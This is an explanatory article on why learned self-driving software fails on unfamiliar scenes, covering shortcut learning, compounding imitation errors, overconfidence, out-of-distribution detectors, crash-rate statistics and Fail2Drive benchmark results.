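# Why learned driving software fails on unfamiliar roads, and how its safety can be estimated

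## What driving software learns and how its safety is counted

An automated vehicle is a car or truck in which a computer does some or all of the driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, defines an automated driving system in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) as hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously.

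Programmers wrote explicit rules for only part of what these vehicles do. The software learns the rest in training, by adjusting itself to fit large collections of recorded driving. A vehicle with learned software can handle many streets that nobody described to it in advance, but it can also fail, sometimes badly, on a scene that its training data lacked. Judging whether such failures are rare enough to accept requires crash statistics, which can also mislead.

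### From street scene to steering

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at a junction while a cyclist, half hidden by a parked van, approaches from the right. Older driving software, which engineers call modular, handles this in stages. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, lists the stages as perception, prediction and planning in its summary of a 2025 talk by a Waymo researcher.

Perception works out what is in the street now. Cameras record colour and shape, and lidar, a sensor that bounces laser light off nearby objects, measures how far away each one is. The software matches the two and produces a list: a stop sign ahead, a van at the kerb, a cyclist moving left at a certain speed. Prediction estimates what the things on that list will do next. The cyclist will probably ride on across the junction but might turn or stop. Planning chooses a path and speed to suit the forecasts, which here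 means braking at the line, waiting and then going. If perception leaves the cyclist off the list, prediction won't forecast their movement and planning won't make the car wait for them.

In early modular systems, people built much of this by hand and used learned networks for narrow jobs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes one Waymo model that detected pedestrians and another that registered when a light turned green. Programmers also decided what information each stage passed to the next. For a vehicle, this might be its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (December 2025). Later stages never received information the programmers had left out, such as which way a pedestrian was facing.

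An end-to-end model replaces the separately built stages with one trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs a driving path. Training alone determines what information the network keeps between input and output. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that putting human values into code proved very difficult.

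The term "end-to-end" can be confusing because it also describes a way of training. Understanding AI quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo as saying that error signals can flow back through a whole system during training even if the system has distinct modules. Waymo's current software works this way. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by Waymo, describes a fast network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, runs alongside it and interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. A third network combines their outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Perception, prediction and planning now all use learning, but engineers can still inspect the list of objects.

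That list is the main practical difference for safety work, because an engineer can compare it with the actual street and find out which stage went wrong. A single network has no ready-made list to check. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in August 2026 that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a high bar favours the company with the longest record. The gap between the two designs may also be narrower than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI noted that Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly single network contains a "safety expert sub-system", about which little is public.

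### Training data and four kinds of unfamiliar scene

In its basic form, training works by imitation. The network receives a recorded scene and outputs a path, and the training program measures how far that path is from the one the recorded driver took. The program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the gap, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. The procedure doesn't include any stated traffic laws or facts about friction, and the network ends up with whatever settings fit the examples.

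The examples therefore matter a great deal. Waymo says it once relied heavily on recordings of good human driving but now has far more driverless miles. It also trains its software in simulation, rewarding and penalizing the software's actions. More data alone does not help much, because most miles resemble earlier ones. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in early 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data the company's fleet collects is useful, according to Tech Brew.

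Statisticians use the word *distribution* for the situations in a body of data and how often each occurs. The training data and the road have different distributions, and learned driving software is reliable only where the two match. A scene is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data in its objects, its conditions or their combination.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, illustrates the idea with a scatter of points on a flat chart. Each point is a piece of training data. The points form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days, and the presumption is that the software will properly handle any new situation that lands inside a cluster. (Real driving data have far more than two dimensions, and Koopman offers the chart as an aid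 to intuition, not as mathematics.)

A road that is still damp after rain falls between the clusters of dry-road and wet-road examples. The software has no examples like it and may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response is somewhere in between. Damp roads may also need their own cluster of examples, which the people collecting the data never gathered.

A frozen or flooded road is far outside both clusters, so the software cannot interpolate between them, and the training data give no basis for a response. The usual remedy for both icy and damp roads is to collect data in those conditions.

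That remedy works less well for events that are part of ordinary driving but very rare. A dry road, for example, is sometimes slippery because of spilled oil or sand. A company could sample dry-day driving without any bias and still record no such patch, because it did not drive enough miles. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample would almost certainly miss the grand prize, which is why most people buy a ticket but has odds of about 1 in 292 million in the US Powerball draw. Severe crashes are also rare and have large consequences, but harmful ones. Koopman expects open-road driving to have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that it has so many kinds of rare event that together they carry much of the risk.

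The last case involves only ordinary objects: pedestrians, poles and stop signs, which any respectable training set contains. The difficulty arises when a person is holding the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding a portable sign, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The two images may differ only in where the bottom of the pole rests and perhaps in a high-visibility vest. On the chart, the combination falls outside every cluster, even though each object falls well inside one.

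People in the industry often call such situations "edge cases", but they define the term differently. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, described them to Tech Brew as odd or unique examples that a driver is unlikely to meet regularly. A school bus is not an edge case by that definition, because school buses are common. Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it rare. Heavy parkas in summer qualify, and so do ordinary construction vests if the training routes avoided construction sites. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently for that reason.

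Koopman's definition suits the problem better because a learned driver's performance depends on what it trained on. But he makes the definition too broad by adding that any mistake without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. A network might also err through imprecision on a scene it has trained on thousands of times. To attribute a failure to unfamiliarity, someone has to show separately that the training data lacked the scene, and outsiders can rarely inspect that data.

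### Who is driving, and where

Crash records mean little unless we know whether a person or the software was in charge of the vehicle. The standard scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, according to NHTSA, the system continuously helps with both steering and speed, but the driver remains fully responsible. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, gives General Motors' SuperCruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples. These are supervised driver assistance systems, so a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, which is very rare, the person may stop watching in specified conditions but must stay in the driver's seat and respond when the system asks. At Level 4, the vehicle drives without human supervision under certain conditions.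 Level 5 would be driverless operation under all conditions, but no such vehicle exists.

A supervised system's crash record depends on both the software and its human supervisor. A good record might be due to good software or to an alert person who kept correcting it. Researchers who want to judge the software's own driving therefore prefer rider-only miles, the miles a vehicle covers with no human driver on board.

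The "certain conditions" of Level 4 make up the vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours for which its makers intend the system to work. One company might restrict its cars to mapped city streets and keep them off the road in snow. Such limits remove some unfamiliar scenes, such as icy roads, but a scene within the domain can still fall outside the training distribution, which describes the data the software learned from. For example, a car could meet a pedestrian carrying a disco ball down a sunny, well-mapped street, a case that Ed Olson, chief executive of the vehicle-software company May Mobility, described to Tech Brew.

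Driverless cars also get help from remote assistance staff, who answer queries from the software or advise it when its confidence is low, for instance on whether a traffic light is red. Koopman complains that company executives present this help as optional advice, and argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without it, except within very tight operating limits. A robotaxi fleet's crash record includes the effect of these staff, good or bad, so even rider-only miles, which have no driver in the car, do not completely isolate the software's performance.

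### Crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. Dividing by miles is necessary because raw counts mostly reflect how much driving took place. US drivers, for example, have far more crashes than Waymo's cars, but they also drive more than three trillion miles a year.

The harder choice is which events to count. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives national totals by severity over 3,294 billion miles, and simple division turns them into rates:

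| US crashes, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Miles per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All police-reported | 6,180,241 | 188 | about 530,000 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 1,676,700 | 51 | about 2 million |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 1.1 | about 91 million |

There are about 170 police-reported crashes for every fatal one, so deaths barely affect a combined crash rate. A fleet could halve its minor collisions, double its fatal ones and still show a much lower total. Researchers also can't safely infer the fatal rate from the minor one, because death depends partly on other factors, such as seat-belt use. In fatal crashes in 2024, 48% of the car and light-truck occupants who died were unbelted, compared with 13% of those who survived, counting only occupants whose seat-belt use was known. Safety studies therefore commonly report several rates. Waymo (2026), for example, gives separate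 results for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, airbag deployments and any reported injury. The serious-injury rate is a useful compromise because it measures grave harm, and serious injuries accumulate faster than deaths.

Another problem is that people do not report the mildest crashes. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, a little over twice the police count. Companies that run automated vehicles, by contrast, must file reports with the federal government, and until a rule change in 2025 they had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. To compare automated vehicles with human drivers fairly, researchers select police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that a person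 would normally report them. US states generally require a report when someone is hurt or when damage passes a threshold, often around $1,000.

Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the rates use different units. A collision between two cars is one crash but two involvements. According to NHTSA figures reprinted by the Council, the 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 2024 involved about 10.9 million vehicles. That is about 188 crashes, or 332 involvements, per 100 million miles. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the involvement rate for human drivers. Using the crash rate instead would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

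NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is roughly one death per 91 million miles. This full-year rate is a better benchmark than the latest official figure, which covers only January to June 2026, because the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release of 10 November 2026, estimates 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. Both figures are projections that the agency will revise.

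NHTSA counts people who die within 30 days of a crash, while the National Safety Council (NSC) counts those who die within a year. This presumably explains part of why NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a slightly higher rate, 1.12, for the same six months. The rate varies far more by state. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, with California at 1.11 and Arizona at 1.50. These rates also cover every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles and heavy trucks, so the national rate of 1.10 is only a rough guide to how people drive on the city streets where robotaxis operate.

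## Why a learned driver fails on an unfamiliar scene, and why it may not notice

The way learned driving software is trained explains much of why it fails on unfamiliar scenes. A network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still drive badly, and its training gives it no reliable way to detect that a scene is new.

### What an average leaves out

The gap that training shrinks is an average over all the examples. With N recorded scenes, training searches for the settings that make this quantity as small as possible:

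average error = (error on scene 1 + error on scene 2 + … + error on scene N) / N

Rare scenes have little influence on the average error. Suppose the network's path is off by 20 centimetres in ordinary scenes and by 10 metres in rare scenes that make up 3 of every 10,000 examples. The rare scenes add only 3 millimetres to the average, so eliminating all the 10-metre errors would improve it no more than reducing the ordinary errors by 1.5%. Engineers can compensate by repeating the rare examples or penalising large errors more heavily. Neither remedy helps with a scene that nobody recorded, because it contributes nothing to the average.

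Statistical theory can guarantee that a network with a low average error on a large sample will also do well, on average, on new scenes from the same distribution, but the guarantee does not cover scenes from a different distribution. Two networks could produce identical paths on every training example, and so have the same training error, yet produce opposite paths on an icy road.

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and tested it on long routes through a simulated town that had supplied almost 40% of its training data. It scored 28.6 on a scale that combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. When they retrained it without that town's data, the score fell to 13.4. Removing the town also made the training data less varied, so the unfamiliar streets may not account for the whole drop. The effect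 is also not universal. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested camera-based planners on areas held out of their training data and found no support for the idea that the planners had simply memorised particular places.

### Shortcuts

Even in a familiar-looking scene, a network can fail if it has learned to rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that accompanied the right action in the training data but was not the reason for it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem. Training does not discourage a shortcut as long as the cue keeps predicting the right action.

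The PlanT 2.0 planner failed when a familiar scene was changed. In CARLA's standard roadworks scene, a warning sign with cones behind it blocks the car's lane, and the car has to go round. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, and the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they put the roadworks back in the car's lane and removed only the cones, the planner failed to react, although the warning sign was still in its path.

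The simulator gave this planner the exact position of every object, so poor perception cannot explain the result. The planner had apparently learned to swerve when cones appeared, wherever they were. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the small variety of obstacles in the simulator. Real roadworks vary much more, which should make such a crude rule harder to rely on, but a planner could still learn a shortcut based on a subtler pattern.

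Shortcuts also go undetected in ordinary testing, because the test scenes usually come from the same collection as the training scenes and contain the same coincidences. Löwens and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real drives. A planner sees one moment of a drive, plans the next four seconds, and is scored on progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. The researchers replaced the camera input of a leading planner with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. This data could show the layout of the road but not the traffic currently on it.

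| Input to the planner | NAVSIM score |
| --- | --- |
| The car's own motion and route command only | 72.9 |
| The same, plus data from earlier drives | 91.1 |
| The same, plus live cameras | 93.7 |
| (Human drivers, for comparison) | 94.8 |

After some retraining, the planner without cameras came within three points of the original, partly because it drove more cautiously. The car's starting motion also provided a lot of information. Most times the planner stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, the car was already braking when the test began.

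This shows that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a planner responds to traffic, since a planner that cannot see any traffic can earn one too. The original planner may still use its cameras. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests on nuScenes, an older collection of recorded drives, where removing the sensor input barely changed the reported errors. Löwens and colleagues found much larger drops in performance on two closed-loop benchmarks, in which the model's own actions change what it sees next.

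### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Some of the most misleading cues are results of the driver's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can achieve a low training error by braking when the light is on and ignoring the pedestrian ahead. On the road, the network won't brake until the light comes on, which happens only when the car brakes. Covering the dashboard makes the network drive better, even though it has less information.

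This mistake, known as causal confusion, can also happen without a dashboard light. A driver's action is usually much the same as it was a fraction of a second earlier, so any input that shows the car's recent movements can be used to predict fairly reliably what the driver will do next. A network can predict most of the actions in a recording by continuing whatever the car was doing. It will be wrong mainly when the action has to change, as when someone steps into the road, and those moments are a small part of the data.

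de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by other researchers, who trained two versions of a network to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One version received the car's recent positions and the other did not. The version with the history was better at predicting recorded driving that it had not trained on, with an error score of 0.83 against 0.99. When it actually drove, it covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied so much between runs that this difference is less secure. A developer who chose between the two on prediction error alone would have picked the worse driver.

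More recent planners have the same weakness. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists copying the expert's previous action and relying on the car's own motion among the known shortcuts of learned planners. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tried to measure the effect using recorded scenes from Waymo. They kept the first second of each scene, which shows how the car was moving, and added new destinations, so a car that went straight in the recording might now have to turn left.

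A planner trained by imitation reached the recorded destination in 51% of the simulated scenes. On the expanded set, with new destinations, it reached the goal in 31%, even though the researchers chose whichever of its proposed paths ended nearest the goal. The new destinations may have been harder to reach, so imitation may not explain the whole drop.

Zhou and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This made the planner less dependent on copying. Completion on the expanded set rose from 31% to 50%, but collisions also rose, from 16% to 22%, and the share of runs that ended off the road tripled to 27%. The imitation planner had often got stuck, and a car that keeps moving has more chances to crash.

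de Haan and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to change the suspected cue and see what happens. Switching the dashboard light on by hand would not make a human driver brake, which exposes the light as an effect. Their method trains one network that can use or ignore each possible cue, then finds the right combination by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the network drive and scoring the results. Letting it drive is easy in a video game but much harder to justify on a public road.

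### Small errors that grow

Even a network that had learned no shortcuts would make small mistakes, and each mistake changes the network's next input. Suppose a car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb. Human drivers usually correct themselves before they get that far, so the recordings contain few views from that position and few examples of steering back from it. The network's next action is therefore less reliable, and the car may drift further, to where the view is even less like the recordings.

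Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the probability of a wrong decision, measured in situations that the human expert encounters. If each decision can add at most 1 unit of cost, the expected extra cost of the copied driver, compared with the expert, is at most

εT²

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains why the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of decisions, T. Before its first mistake, the driver errs with probability ε at each decision, so the first mistake comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the driver is completely lost from then on, it gets that decision and all the later ones wrong, making T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying this count by its probability and summing over every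 t gives an expected total of roughly εT²/2 when mistakes are rare.

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) and 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 units of cost. The informal sum is about 4.9, because even a driver that never recovers usually makes some correct decisions before its first mistake. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive raises the bound from 10 to 40, but raises the figure for independent mistakes only to 0.2.

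The remedy is to collect data on recovering from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the correct action, and the training program adds those examples to the dataset and trains the network again. After several rounds, the data include the positions that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then roughly

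uεT

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 0.1 units instead of 10.

That hundredfold improvement depends on two conditions. First, the learner must keep its error rate at 1 in 1,000 in situations it gets itself into, which may be much harder than on the expert's tidy recordings. Second, the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. That is a reasonable assumption for a car that has drifted within its lane, but no later action can undo a serious collision. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound goes back to εT². Corrective data therefore help more with gradual drift than with a single disastrous decision.

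Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner learned from a rule-based driver that always began its lane change at about the same distance from an obstacle. When they moved the car closer, to a position the rule-based driver had never been in, the planner did not steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle.

Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain copying can keep total error growing only in proportion to the number of steps, T, without corrective data. Their result assumes that the network is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for assigning a low probability to the expert's action. It also assumes that the expert always responds to the same situation in the same way and that the network can reproduce the expert exactly.

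Steering and braking vary continuously, which complicates learning to drive by imitation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, and longer demonstrations do not help. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid that growth, which is a reason to change the data.

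These results describe the worst case, which may not be typical. Foster and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot, whose movements are continuous, and its performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task got longer. So the figures of 10 and 0.1 illustrate how errors can build up, but they are not forecasts for a real car. For a drive of 1,000 decisions, the εT² bound reaches 1,000 units, which is already the most a driver could lose.

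### Confident and wrong

A car that could detect when it was misinterpreting a scene could slow down or request help. Koopman regards this detection as a huge technical challenge because learned systems tend to be overconfident on edge cases. A robotaxi can benefit from remote assistance only if it detects that it needs help.

A deliberately simple example shows where the overconfidence can come from. Suppose a network classifies roads as dry or wet using a single measurement of how shiny the surface is. Dry roads in the training data measure about 2 and wet roads about 4. Training puts the boundary at 3, and the network turns a measurement x into a probability with a standard formula:

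probability of "wet" = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 3)))

A typical wet road, at 4, gets a 98% probability of being wet. A damp road, at 3, gets 50%, which is a useful sign of doubt. A sheet of ice might measure 8, far beyond anything in the training data, and the network would classify it as wet with a probability above 99.9999%. The formula measures the road's distance from the boundary and ignores how close it is to any known example, so in this example the network is most confident about the surface least like its training data. It also cannot answer "neither", because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

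Real networks use thousands of measurements and draw much more complicated boundaries, so their confidence does not always rise as scenes get stranger, but nothing in ordinary training makes it fall. Training with the logarithmic loss pushes confidence up, because a network that already classifies every example correctly can still reduce its error by making its probabilities more extreme.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

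Engineers can add a separate check that flags inputs unlike the training data. The check that takes the least computation flags an input when the network's confidence, meaning its highest output probability, falls below a threshold. In the example above, it would flag the damp road but miss the ice.

Another option is to train an ensemble, a group of perhaps five networks that start from different random settings, and compare their outputs. The outputs tend to agree where the training data determine the answer. On an unfamiliar icy road, one network might continue at speed while another brakes, and that disagreement is the warning. An ensemble of five needs roughly five times the computing of a single network. Its members also learn from the same recordings, so they can share a shortcut. If all five had learned to swerve around cones, they would make the same mistake and their agreement would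 hide it.

A detector can also look inside the network. Before producing an output, a network converts the scene into a long list of internal numbers, called features. The detector measures how far the features of a new scene, z, lie from those of the training scenes. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. The formula gives more weight to differences in directions where the training scenes hardly vary. This approach could detect the ice if the features preserve what is unusual about it, but networks tend to discard details that did not help in training. If detecting where a signpost meets the ground never helped, a road worker holding a portable stop sign may produce almost the same features as a pedestrian beside a fixed one.

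The fourth method measures reconstruction error. A second network learns to compress and rebuild ordinary road images, on the theory that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. However, the error reflects how strange an image looks rather than how dangerous the situation is. A garish mural might trigger a needless alarm, while the network could rebuild the scene with the road worker well because every object in it is ordinary.

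Any of these detectors will also raise false alarms, and when unfamiliar scenes are rare, most alarms will be false. Researchers often compare detectors at the setting that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that a detector at this setting raises a false alarm on just 1% of familiar scenes, and that 0.03% of all scenes are unfamiliar. These are the results for a million scenes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
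| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Familiar | 9,997 | 989,703 | 999,700 |

Only 285 of the 10,282 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 36. The detector is accurate on most scenes, but familiar scenes outnumber unfamiliar ones by more than 3,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on familiar scenes produces most of the alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about 1 alarm in 4.5 correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.03%, which is roughly the share of scenes that are unfamiliar.

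The 95% and 1% in this calculation are assumptions, not measurements of a particular detector. The 0.03% comes from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which found rare, challenging situations in about that share of Waymo's logged miles. Rare situations are not the same as unfamiliar ones, so the true share of miles with unfamiliar situations could be higher or lower.

Whether 1 in 36 is good enough depends on what the car does when the alarm goes off. If it only slows down a little, 35 unnecessary slowdowns for each useful one may be acceptable. Hard braking is riskier because a car that stops for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Calls to remote staff would add up quickly. A detector that checked one scene every ten seconds would give each car a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would produce one every second. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce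 false alarms, but the detector would then miss more than 15 of the 300 unfamiliar scenes.

The detection rate is also uncertain, because researchers can only measure it on unfamiliar scenes that somebody has already thought of or recorded. A detector that catches 95% of those scenes may do worse on scenes that nobody anticipated.

### How far training carries over

This theory doesn't establish how often unfamiliar scenes occur on real roads. It also doesn't establish how badly a network will do on them, since a network can perform well without a guarantee. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) measured how much performance drops on unfamiliar scenes for software that predicts where road users will go. The study sorted recorded traffic by the context of a road user's own motion and surroundings and by the context of how others nearby behaved, then withheld some combinations of the two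 from training.

When both contexts were familiar but had never occurred together, the average prediction error was 5.0% higher than on familiar combinations. When at least one context was entirely new, it was 14.7% higher. Changes to the model reduced those gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%. This gradual decline is evidence against the idea that learned software fails abruptly as soon as it leaves its training distribution. But an average can hide a few very large errors, which matter most for safety. The contexts also came from maps and recorded movements, not from the appearance of objects, so the experiment could not test a case like the road worker's sign.

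Unfamiliar scenes are harder to define for large pretrained models. A vision-language model trained on internet data may have processed many pictures of frozen roads and of workers holding signs, even if its driving data contain none. The bounds on copied driving do not cover this case because they do not describe how much general knowledge carries over into steering and braking.

The early evidence is discouraging but limited. Stoler and colleagues argue that large-scale pretraining on its own is less effective for driving because driving behaviour has a heavy tail. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) found that one driving model built on a vision-language model still performed much worse on altered scenes. Both groups tested research models, not the software in commercial robotaxis.

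## Controlled tests of driving models on unfamiliar scenes

A driving model may do badly on an unfamiliar scene because the scene is unfamiliar or because the junction is hard. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing about a scene and keep the rest the same. Fail2Drive, a benchmark that Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, does this with 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair cover the same stretch of road with the same traffic settings. One has a standard CARLA situation or no special event, and the other differs by one targeted change.

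The changes fall into 17 classes. In one class, a deer or a pig crosses the road instead of a pedestrian. In another, the car in front brakes hard with its brake lights off. In others, a parked car sits at an odd angle, stickers or snow cover part of a stop sign, or the pavement has a crowd that the driving model should ignore. The routes average only 219 metres, so a failure usually has one obvious cause.

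Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, running each three times. Six drive from simulated camera images, and one of these, TransFuser++, also uses lidar. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, is the planner that swerved around cones in the earlier experiments. It instead gets the exact position of every object from the simulator.

A run succeeds if the car finishes the route in time without an infraction. The benchmark also uses a driving score, which gives partial credit, and combines the driving score D with the success rate S in a harmonic mean:

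combined score = 2DS / (D + S)

The result lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it is zero if the model never succeeds.

| Model | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop in success | Relative drop in combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
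| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The learned models' average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%, a relative drop of 22.8%. A model that drives badly everywhere can also have a small drop. Orion and TCP lost the least on the combined score, but Orion had already failed on nearly half of the familiar routes and TCP on more than half.

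The expert in the last row is a program of hand-written rules that, like PlanT 2.0, receives exact object positions. Its tiny loss shows that a car can complete the changed routes. But Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the program to handle these particular scenes, so its result isn't evidence that hand-written rules cope better with surprises.

### New behaviour is harder than new objects

Four of the models, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, drove the familiar routes well. On average, the combined score for these four fell by about 4% when the scene included objects that the car should ignore, such as roadworks in the next lane. It fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 33.6% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when the scene required behaviour that was rare or absent in the training data.

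In one example, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. In the standard training scenes, a car can always get past an obstacle. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, even though it was given the position of every object. TransFuser++ did best, with a drop of 26.7%, but in one published example it detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

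Another class puts a large wall across the road, and on four of its five routes the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to 0, and none completed a run. SimLingo adjusted its path to fit the road in the picture and identified a car there. The picture cannot fully explain the failures, because the models also failed on the route without a painted road, and TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to a solid surface whatever is painted on it.

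These two results overstate the effect of unfamiliarity alone. The familiar version of a scene with a blocked road or a wall is the same road with nothing on it, so the comparison includes the difficulty of dealing with any obstruction. The same is true of the scenes where pedestrians walk along the car's lane. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 on the empty road to 19.7 with pedestrians, where it collided in 87% of runs.

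The comparison is cleaner when both routes contain an obstacle. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced CARLA's usual obstacles with other objects, the four models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100. Many of the new objects came from the same source as the originals, so unfamiliar graphics are unlikely to be the main problem. TransFuser++ did not plan a path around obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data.

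Changes to the standard roadworks scene showed that different models rely on different cues. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 without the cones, even with the sign still in place. This confirms in closed-loop driving a shortcut that its developers had found earlier. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles.

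Some of the recorded failures would matter little on a real road. SimLingo's infractions at stop signs rose from 6% to 33% of runs when stickers or snow covered part of the sign. It had recognised the signs, but CARLA penalised it for stopping too far back from the line. Each class also has only about six pairs of routes, which is too few to make a difference of a few points between two models convincing, although a drop from 100 to 0 is.

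### Seeing an obstacle and driving into it

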